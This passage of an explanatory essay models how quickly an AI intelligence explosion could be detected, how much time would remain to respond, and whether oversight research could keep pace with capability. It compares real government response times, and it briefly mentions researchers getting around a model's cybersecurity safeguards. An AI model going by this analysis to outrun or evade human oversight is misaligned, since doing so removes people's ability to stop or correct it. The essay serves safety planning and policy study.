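Li and colleagues calculate how long it would take to detect such a change under very favourable conditions. In their model, AI software progresses through separate improvements that arrive at random times. Each multiplies the quality of the software by the same factor. The observer sees every improvement, knows exactly when it arrived, and has to choose between two hypotheses:

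- Under steady progress, improvements keep arriving at the same average rate, *v*.
- Under accelerating progress, each improvement raises the rate by the same factor, so that after *k* improvements it is *v* e^(*k*ℓ).

Software quality grows exponentially even under the first hypothesis, so the observer has to look at the gaps between improvements, which get shorter on average only under the second. The quantity ℓ = ε log(1 + *h*) measures how quickly the gaps shrink, where ε is the excess exponent and *h* is the size of an improvement (1 for a doubling). With ε at 0.39, ℓ is 0.27 for a doubling, so each doubling makes the next arrive about 1.31 times as fast.

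At first the two hypotheses predict almost the same gaps. After *k* improvements, the logarithms of the predicted rates differ by *k*ℓ. While that difference is small, the next gap provides evidence of about half its square, or *k*²ℓ²/2. (The measure of evidence is the average logarithm of how much more probable the true hypothesis makes the observation than the false one does.) Over *n* gaps, the total is

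(ℓ²/2) × (0² + 1² + 2² + … + (*n* − 1)²) ≈ ℓ²*n*³/6.

The evidence therefore grows as the cube of the number of improvements. Doubling the number of improvements gives about eight times as much evidence, because the observer sees more gaps and the later gaps differ more between the hypotheses.

A given error rate requires a fixed amount of evidence, so *n*³ℓ² must reach a fixed value. For a 5% chance of error under either hypothesis, the number of improvements needed is approximately

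*n* ≈ 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3).

The constant is the cube root of 12 × 1.645², where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution. The rule is most accurate for small improvements. It gives 7.6 for doublings, while the exact calculation gives nine, because the error rate is still 6.4% after eight doublings and falls to 3.3% after nine.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months on average, the model reaches infinity after an average of 19 months. Each doubling cuts the expected time left to about 0.763 of what it was before. After nine, the expected time left is

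19 × 0.763⁹ ≈ 1.7 months,

or 8.8% of the original 19 months, though chance could make it less than one month or nearly three. The ninth doubling arrives after 17.3 months on average. These are the same nine doublings as in the seventeen-month calculation by Chan and colleagues, so an ideal observer who insists on a 5% error rate would reach a decision just as that calculation ends.

Smaller improvements make acceleration much easier to detect in time. The table uses the 5% error rate. Its last column follows from the model, where the expected time left falls in proportion as the pace rises.

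| Size of each improvement | Number needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left | Pace at the decision, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 3 times |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 11 times |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 8 or 9 days | 89 times |

With 1% improvements, the observer sees 130 gaps before the software becomes four times as good, and 60% of the expected time is still left. With tenfold improvements, the software is 100,000 times as good by the time the observer has seen enough gaps to judge. Routine efficiency gains may resemble the top row, while a new way of training models may resemble the lower ones. Li and colleagues say the size of an improvement has no direct counterpart in real data, so nobody knows which row is closest to the truth.

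### Why a real observer would probably need longer

The ideal observer knows the original rate and how much each improvement would raise it. Li and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that an observer who doesn't know the original rate needs about 1.59 times as many improvements. For doublings, that would mean 15 improvements instead of nine, and the expected time left would fall from 1.7 months to about ten days. If the observer doesn't know the strength of the acceleration, no fixed number of improvements is enough to detect every case, because the acceleration could always be too slight to notice.

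The observer also knows when any acceleration would have begun, and decides once, after a preset number of improvements. A real monitor would have to search for the starting date and would probably check repeatedly, which increases the risk of a false alarm. Ten independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Repeated checks on a growing record are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

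Counting improvements would be difficult too. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model and grouped into 372 families of related results. A day later the maintainers withdrew three because of a sign error. Someone might reasonably count 722, 719, 372 or far fewer new ideas, depending on which results mattered and which had survived checking. Li and colleagues point out that real observers see manuscripts, experiments and model releases, whereas the observer in their model sees every effective idea.

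Some real observers would have information that the model leaves out. An employee might know that their company was about to hand most of its research to AI, and could expect an acceleration before the time between improvements began to shrink. The calculation gives a limit only on what anyone could learn from the timing of improvements.

### What acceleration reveals about the rest of the curve

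Choosing between two known curves is much easier than predicting where an unknown one leads. Ord shows that returns measured over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. His test for a singularity is whether the times needed for all the gains add up to a finite total, which depends entirely on gains that haven't happened yet.

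Suppose software follows the explosive curve from the earlier example until it is a thousand times as good as at the start. If it stays on the curve, its quality goes to infinity about a month later. It could instead settle into steady exponential growth or reach a ceiling. The record up to the thousandfold improvement would be identical in all these cases, so no statistical test of it could tell them apart.

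Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continues, capability grows as e^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months, and never becomes infinite, even though rising growth rates imply a singularity under the standard growth equation. He still counts returns above 1 as evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as evidence against it. Observers can also consider whether returns are rising or falling and how far the generation time could shrink. But close to the borderline, small errors in rough measurements would reverse the prediction.

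This uncertainty matters less for recognising a takeoff than for predicting a singularity. On the curve in Ord's example, capability would be about 1,300 times its starting level after one year and about three trillion times after two. People who had to respond to such growth would need to know whether it would reach the end mark of the takeoff, and would have little use for knowing whether it eventually diverged. Whether it reached the end mark would depend on any ceiling on capability and on what people did in the meantime.

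### Knowing that nobody can prevent completion

A positive result from a test with a 5% error rate can leave the chance that progress is accelerating well below 95%. Suppose an observer initially puts that chance at 20%. The test correctly detects acceleration in 19% of all cases (95% of 20%) and gives a false positive in another 4% (5% of 80%), so a positive result raises the chance to 19/23, or 83%. If a real acceleration has a 70% chance of continuing to completion when nobody intervenes, the chance of completion through that acceleration is only 58%.

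Recognition also depends on what the named group could still do, so even a reliable forecast of completion would not be enough. The timing of improvements provides almost no evidence about that, because it could be the same whether governments could shut down every large data centre or none. An observer would also have to know where the chips were, how many of them a dangerous system needed, and whether the governments would cooperate.

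An AI company's researchers might therefore be the first to detect an acceleration but poorly placed to judge whether governments could stop it. Officials might be better able to judge that but learn of the acceleration later. Chan and colleagues warn that companies use the relevant systems internally first, so substantial automation could happen without outsiders seeing it.

Recognition also comes too late for prevention, since by definition it cannot happen before commitment. A group that wants to prevent a takeoff has to act while the outcome is still open, and therefore on weaker evidence. If it accepts a 20% error rate instead of 5%, Li and colleagues' approximate rule gives about five doublings instead of nine. Even if the exact number were six, nearly four months would be left instead of 1.7. The higher error rate makes it more likely that a false alarm will interrupt useful research,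 a risk that may be acceptable for a brief pause but not for a permanent ban.

Chan and colleagues want policymakers to prepare responses in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, much like the drill that Yudkowsky's reader suggested. A government might decide beforehand that companies must pause certain automated research if the measured pace of progress triples. Officials could then act without first showing that a takeoff was inevitable, provided that someone could measure the pace.

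### What the instruments of 2026 could measure

METR's time horizon is a widely cited measure of general AI progress, but Ord notes that its test tasks take people 16 hours at most, and that METR says the current version cannot estimate longer horizons. According to Chan and colleagues, horizons doubled about every seven months at first and have doubled about every three months since 2024. If they kept doubling every three months for a year after a system reached 16 hours, the horizon would rise to 256 hours, or more than six working weeks. If the doubling time had instead fallen to six weeks, the horizon would rise to 4,096 hours, or about two working years. The current tests could not distinguish these cases, although the second would be a dramatic acceleration.

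Anthropic's index of research automation estimates how much of the company's research AI carries out largely on its own, which is closer to the cause of an explosion. Chan and colleagues note that the figure rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which makes the figures harder for outsiders to trust.

The index is also hard to extrapolate because different curves fit the two figures equally well. The share doubled about once a month on average, and if it kept doing so it would reach 100% around October. But growth usually slows as a share approaches 100%. If the ratio of automated to other work kept doubling monthly instead, the share would reach 90% around the turn of the year and 99% around April 2027.

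A rising share of automated work doesn't translate directly into faster research either. Suppose that automated work takes no time and that people do the rest at their usual speed:

| Share of research automated | Speed of research compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times |
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

In this simple case, the rise from 1% to 26% speeds up research by only about a third, while the rise from 90% to 99% makes it ten times as fast. Small errors in the index would therefore matter most near full automation. Real research is less simple, because AI also helps people with the remaining work, and experiments still take time and computing power.

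OpenAI's count of agent workdays is even less informative. It measures how long agents run, and Li and colleagues caution that it doesn't estimate how much effective research labour the agents provide. OpenAI acknowledges that growth in its computing power makes the figures harder to interpret.

Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring standard reports from AI companies. These could include the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient, which would help detect the start of an explosion. Companies would also report how they divide spending between human staff, computing power for experiments and computing power to run AI researchers, which would help estimate the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues could not find data on this breakdown. Some companies already publish indicators voluntarily, but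 coverage is uneven. Existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI that companies use in their own research or don't specify which indicators to report.

These reports would have to be frequent. In the seventeen-month calculation, the last four doublings together take just over three months, so software could become almost sixteen times as good between one quarterly report and the next. Chan and colleagues also suggest placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants. An inspector on site could see changes as they happened, but a government would still need a way to act quickly on the warning.

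Even with good data, people might disagree about what counts as an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues admit that it is difficult to define one precisely enough to measure, and they leave this to future work. A rule requiring companies to report the onset of an explosion would therefore need a definition that doesn't yet exist. A rule could avoid this problem by requiring them to report a specified rise in the pace of progress instead.

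### Claims that the takeoff has already begun

Some technology leaders have announced the start of the takeoff without waiting for such measurements. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that it had started. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, said in January 2026 that the world had entered the singularity. Both men lead companies that benefit when investors expect rapid progress, so their statements alone are weak evidence. Whether they were right also depends on what counts as the start.

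If a takeoff starts when AI progress can keep accelerating without more people or computing power, both announcements were premature. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, concluded in September 2026 that automation had not yet raised productivity enough for an explosion, though newer systems were probably approaching that threshold. Musk's claim is also wrong if he used "singularity" as Vinge did, to mean the arrival of intelligence greater than human, because AI in January 2026 still needed people to correct much of its work. If he meant a mathematical singularity, Ord's result implies that no record of past progress could have established the claim.

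A looser definition dates the start from when progress at a leading company began to speed up. METR's study puts this at around October 2025 for Anthropic, about four months after Altman's announcement and three months before Musk's. By that definition, Altman was early and Musk was roughly right, although the speed-up is much less clear when METR includes models from all developers.

Even if correct, neither announcement would mean that the takeoff was inevitable. In practice, recognition might take more than a year. METR published its finding in November 2026, about thirteen months after the acceleration it describes, and needed Anthropic's internal data to reach it.

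## How much time would remain, and how to measure it

The time remaining runs from when an observer recognises that a takeoff is under way to when the takeoff is complete. An observer who takes thirteen months to confirm the takeoff therefore has thirteen months fewer to respond. The time remaining also depends on which group's powers are being considered and on the unit used to measure it.

### The longest it could be

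Nobody can recognise an outcome as inevitable while the named group could still prevent it. Recognition therefore can't come before commitment, which sets an upper limit:

completion − recognition ≤ completion − commitment.

In the first example of the four dates, commitment fell on 1 April and completion on 1 October, so the time remaining could not exceed six months. Recognition on 1 June left four months. Someone who became convinced on 1 February that the takeoff was inevitable might correctly predict the October date and count eight months, but their belief would be wrong for the first two months because the group could still have stopped the takeoff.

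The limit on remaining time is lower for more powerful groups, because commitment comes later for them. In the invented case of the laboratories and the governments, commitment came in January 2027 for a single laboratory and in January 2029 for the governments. If the takeoff finished at the end of 2030, the laboratory could have up to four years and the governments only two. A coalition that could stop a takeoff until its final week would have at most a week in which to know that the takeoff was inevitable. A short remaining time may therefore mean that the group kept the power to stop the takeoff for longer, so it is not always bad news.

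Once the group recognises that the takeoff is inevitable, it is too late to prevent it, but the group can still use the remaining time to protect computer networks or influence how the resulting AI behaves.

### Why forecasts don't sharpen as the end approaches

Even an observer who recognised on the right day that a takeoff had become inevitable wouldn't know when it would finish, so the time remaining is a probability distribution. Li and colleagues calculate this distribution for their model, in which improvements arrive at random times and the takeoff ends when capability becomes infinite.

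Suppose that each improvement doubles the quality of AI software and that the excess exponent ε is 0.39. Let *m* be the average wait for the next doubling at the current pace. The wait after that averages 0.763*m*, the next 0.763²*m*, and so on. Each actual wait is random, so the time left is

*m* × (*e*₀ + 0.763*e*₁ + 0.763²*e*₂ + …),

where the *e*s are independent random numbers that average 1 and follow an exponential distribution.

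Only *m* changes as the takeoff proceeds. Each doubling multiplies *m* by 0.763, and the remaining waits form the same infinite series on a smaller scale. The expression in brackets therefore has the same distribution at every stage, a property known as self-similarity. This also holds between doublings, because exponential waits are memoryless. However long an observer has already waited for the next doubling, the expected further wait is still *m*.

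The bracket averages 1/(1 − 0.763) = 4.22. It is below 2.15 in 5% of cases and above 7.10 in another 5%. The table turns these figures into calendar time:

| Current average wait for a doubling | Average time left | 5% of cases are shorter than | 5% of cases are longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 19 months | 9.7 months | 31.9 months |
| 1 month | 4.2 months | 2.1 months | 7.1 months |
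| 1 week | 30 days | 15 days | 50 days |
| 1 day | 4.2 days | 2.1 days | 7.1 days |

The range narrows from 22 months to five days, but its late end is always 3.3 times its early end, so the relative uncertainty stays the same. People normally expect both the absolute and the relative uncertainty of a forecast to shrink as an event gets closer.

The forecast date also changes as time passes. At the start, the average forecast is month 19. If the first doubling arrives after one month, the forecast becomes earlier, at month 15.5. If eight months pass without a doubling, the forecast slips to month 27, then returns to month 22.5 when the doubling arrives. The next doubling accounts for only 24% of the average time left but 42% of the variance in the time left, so much of the uncertainty is always about when the next doubling will arrive.

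How wide the range is depends on the size of the improvements. These figures from Li and colleagues all start from the same average pace:

| Size of each improvement | Average time left | 5% to 95% range | Chance of less than 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
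| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

The date is harder to predict when progress comes from a few large improvements, because they can all come early or all come late, whereas many small ones average out. Improvements of mixed size make it harder still. With the average fixed at 4.22 doubling times, the standard deviation is 37% of the average if all improvements are doublings, and 49% for one family of mixed sizes that the paper examines. All the times and chances in the table depend on how the model defines an equal starting pace, but the standard deviation as a share of the average does not.

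### Why the average wait is infinite

The 4.22 figure is for an observer who knows that the returns ratio *r* is 1.39. The average time left would be 2.1 current doubling times if *r* were 1.9, and 7.7 if *r* were 1.2. An observer who measured the current pace perfectly but didn't know *r* could therefore be wrong about the average by a factor of more than three.

To see what this does to the forecast, Li and colleagues use their illustrative distribution for *r*, in which the chance that *r* exceeds 1 is 74%. They leave out the random timing and use the formula for the smooth curve. From a starting growth rate of 0.154 a month, capability becomes infinite after

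*T*\* = 1/(0.154ε) ≈ 6.49/ε months.

Among the cases with *r* above 1, the median wait is 17.3 months. The wait exceeds five years in 15% of these cases and ten years in 7.4%. The mean wait is infinite, even though all of these cases end in an explosion. Across all cases, including those with no explosion, the chance of an explosion within five years is about 63%.

The long waits come from values of *r* just above 1. The wait exceeds five years only if *r* is below 1.107, and ten years only if *r* is below 1.054. Because the distribution doesn't thin out near 1, halving the range between 1 and the cutoff roughly halves the chance that *r* falls within it, while doubling the minimum wait. For large *t*, the chance that the wait exceeds *t* months is about 8.67/*t*.

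This is why the average wait is infinite. Waits of 10 to 20 years add about six months to it. Waits of 20 to 40 years are half as likely but twice as long, so they add another six months, and so does every doubling after that.

Half of the explosive cases finish within a year and a half, so an infinite average is no reason to expect a long wait. The average is infinite only if the takeoff is treated as ending at infinity. If it ends at a thousandfold improvement in software, then even at *r* = 1 the wait is ten doublings of 4.5 months, or 45 months. Every case with *r* above 1 finishes sooner, so the average is finite. A forecaster who quotes an average wait should therefore state the endpoint used, or give the median and range instead.

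An observer with good evidence of an accelerating takeoff would also have some evidence that *r* was well above 1, which would make very long waits less likely. Learning about *r* can reduce the uncertainty about how long the wait will be, but the uncertainty from the random timing of improvements would remain.

### What a remaining month is worth

Calendar time is the easiest unit to understand, but the same stretch of a takeoff can look long or short in other units. The next table compares the whole takeoff with what remains at its calendar midpoint. It uses the smooth curve with *r* = 1.39 and ends at a thousandfold improvement, after 15.5 months.

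| Unit | Whole takeoff | Left at the halfway date | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 15.5 months | 7.8 months | 50% |
| Doublings of software quality | 10 | 7.6 | 77% |
| Decisions by a body that needs three months for each | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Work by AI researchers, in years of the starting workforce's output | 59 years | 58 years | 97% |
| Influence of a group whose influence halves every three months, in months at full strength | 4.2 months | 0.6 months | 14% |

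After half the calendar time, software is only about five times as good as at the start, so most of the improvement is still to come. If each round of improvement doubles software quality, 7.6 rounds remain at that point. If each round is worth ten doublings, the whole takeoff is a single round, so nobody can inspect an intermediate system.

Counting decisions is more useful for a government than counting rounds. In the example, the body decides every three months. Software would improve about threefold before the body's next decision, sixfold between that decision and its final one, and another elevenfold after that, so each decision would have to cover more change than the one before.

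In the last row of the table, a month at half influence counts as half a month. By this measure, the remaining 7.8 months equal only about 18 days at the group's original influence. The rate of decline is invented, but the calculation shows how a group could have most of a year left and very little opportunity to use it.

*Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a forum essay based on discussions at a 2019 summer programme for researchers, argues that calendar time is the wrong unit. Bostrom worried that a fast takeoff would leave people too little time to react, but this assumes that they keep working at their present speed. In one of the essay's examples, engineers create human-level AI by simulating people who keep their human values. The simulations would speed up humanity's own thinking, so people might stay in control of a takeoff that lasted only a few days. A less exotic example of such a speed-up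 is better programming tools that make every computer scientist a hundred times as effective.

The essay therefore proposes measuring a takeoff by how much AI alignment work people can do before the takeoff ends. It suggests two rough measures, the number of AI safety papers and the total economic output that comes from people, in the hope that someone will find a better one.

A reader objected that people can raise their output enormously in a crisis, as they did in the Second World War, so nobody knows in advance how much work they will do in a given period. The reader added that nobody knows how much work alignment requires either, and concluded that people should simply want more clock time.

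The second objection applies equally to clock time, because nobody knows how many months alignment requires either. A measure of work can still show which of two policies would allow more alignment work. The first objection is more serious for forecasting, since converting months into work requires predicting how productive people and their tools will be.

Another difficulty suggested by the table is that AI research labour is concentrated at the end of the takeoff. The total is equal to 59 years of labour at the starting rate, but half of it comes in the last 19 days, when software is already more than 300 times as good as at the start. If safety research received a fixed share of the labour, half of the safety work would also be done in those 19 days. If people had to check the results before relying on them, most of the work might arrive too late to use.

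Some steps don't speed up. Suppose a 12-month response consists of nine months of analysis and drafting and a three-month public consultation. Doing the analysis and drafting a hundred times as fast shortens the response to just over three months. Clock time remains the better unit for steps that have to wait for people, elections or construction.

### Whether oversight could keep pace

If AI also does the safety research, faster AI speeds up both sides of the race. In Li and colleagues' model of this race, a fixed share θ of AI labour works on oversight *S*, which covers alignment, monitoring and control, and the rest works on capability *A*:

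d*A*/d*t* = *c* *A*^(1−β) ((1 − θ)*kA*)^λ

d*S*/d*t* = *c*ₛ *S*^(1−βₛ) (θ*kA*)^λₛ.

Here λₛ is the return to labour in oversight research and βₛ is the rate at which its ideas get harder to find.

Near the end of the explosion, the solution implies that *S* grows in proportion to *A* raised to the power (λₛ − ε)/βₛ, provided that λₛ is above ε. Suppose ideas in oversight get harder to find at the same rate as ideas in capabilities research, so that βₛ is 1.01:

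| Returns to oversight research, λₛ | Growth in oversight for each tenfold rise in capability, late in the explosion |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 16 times |
| 1.4 | 10 times |
| 1.2 | 6 times |
| Below 0.39 | Oversight stops at a finite level while capability becomes infinite |

Oversight pulls ahead in the long run only if its excess exponent, λₛ − βₛ, is greater than ε. The fixed share affects the long-run outcome only if λₛ − βₛ exactly equals ε, in which case it determines the final ratio. With the same parameters on both sides, raising the share from 10% to 50% would make that ratio 21 times as high.

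Devoting a larger share of spending to safety can still change how much oversight exists at a given date and how long people have to intervene, so Li and colleagues warn against concluding that such spending is useless. A real takeoff ends at a finite level of capability, so these effects may matter more than the ratio of oversight to capability as capability goes to infinity. The model also assumes that this ratio is a good measure of safety. If developers needed to solve only a few problems once, oversight could fall far behind capability and still be sufficient.

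In one of the paper's examples, developers divert a growing share of AI labour to oversight until almost all of it works there, which slows the explosion to exponential growth. The returns to oversight are so weak that it still grows at only half the rate of capability, and the ratio of oversight to capability falls towards zero. Li and colleagues recommend measuring the returns to oversight research as well as its budget. Estimates of λₛ and βₛ are needed to tell which row of the table applies.

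### How early a response has to start

The distribution of the time left gives a rule for planning. Suppose a measure takes 12 months to put in place and must be ready before the explosion with 95% probability. With doubling-sized improvements, the time left exceeds 2.148*m* in 95% of cases, so work has to start while

*m* ≥ 12/2.148 = 5.59 months.

The example begins with an average doubling time of 4.5 months, so a planner who waited until then would be too late, though the measure would still have an 86% chance of being ready. If the measure took three months longer than planned, work on it would have had to start when doublings took seven months.

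A rule of this kind triggers a response when progress reaches a set pace rather than on a set date, which suits a takeoff whose predicted date keeps changing. It assumes that the planner knows the model's parameters. Waiting for more certainty leaves less time to respond. If an ideal observer insists on a 5% error rate and waits for nine doublings, the average doubling time has by then fallen to 12 days, and only measures that take less than about 26 days would be ready in time with 95% probability.

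A government has acted that quickly at least once. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon reported a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. The order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the shutdown the next day.

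Repairs took longer. Anthropic trained a separate AI system to detect and block the reported technique, and says it works in more than 99% of test cases (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls*, 2026). Access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

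The government could move fast because it already had the legal power and had to deal with only one company on its own territory. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order restricted who could use two finished models but did not require Anthropic to stop training new ones, so a takeoff inside the company could have continued.

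Acting quickly also meant relying on disputed evidence. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and later said that several rival models could find the same software flaws.

A company can stop work just as quickly, as OpenAI did when it began its 11-day pause.

Routine government procedures are slower. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the US government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). It also gives federal agencies 30 and 60 days to strengthen their cybersecurity (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026). On 4 October President Trump announced a federal task force on AI, which has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility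 Accord*, 2026). Its report is therefore due at the start of February 2027, and any action based on it would come later.

Laws take longer still. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to stop their most advanced models. He asked its sponsor to revise it with expert help, and signed a replacement about a year later, in autumn 2025. The new law requires large developers to disclose certain safety incidents, according to UA.News' *California Governor Newsom orders study of AI kill switches*.

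The table applies the 95% rule to these cases, treating each as a response that had to be finished before the explosion. The last column counts doublings from the start of the example, when the average doubling time is 4.5 months.

| Response | Time it takes | Shortest average doubling time at which it can start | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off two models after a US order | About 1 day | 11 hours | After 21 doublings |
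| Building and testing a new safeguard for Fable 5 | 19 days | 9 days | After 10 doublings |
| Government assessment of a new model | 30 days | 14 days | After 8 doublings |
| Federal task force report | 120 days | 8 weeks | After 3 doublings |
| California's replacement law | About 12 months | 5.6 months | Before the example begins |

These times leave out how long it takes to notice the problem and decide to act. The first row also relies on the part of the curve where software is already two million times as good as at the start, which is where the model is least believable.

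The time treaties take varies too much for a single row. The Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect about two months after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in August 1963, but they had spent years discussing a ban. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has still not taken effect. If governments began negotiating a treaty only after recognition, it would almost certainly not take effect before a takeoff on the example's timescale was over.

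A government can respond to a takeoff faster if its legislature has already approved the emergency powers it needs. A report by California Governor Gavin Newsom's administration, published on 16 November 2026, recommends letting state officials order developers to halt a dangerous model. The order would take effect at once, and developers could challenge it in court afterwards. The legislature would first have to approve this power, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They might have that evidence early enough for a shutdown to prevent a takeoff.
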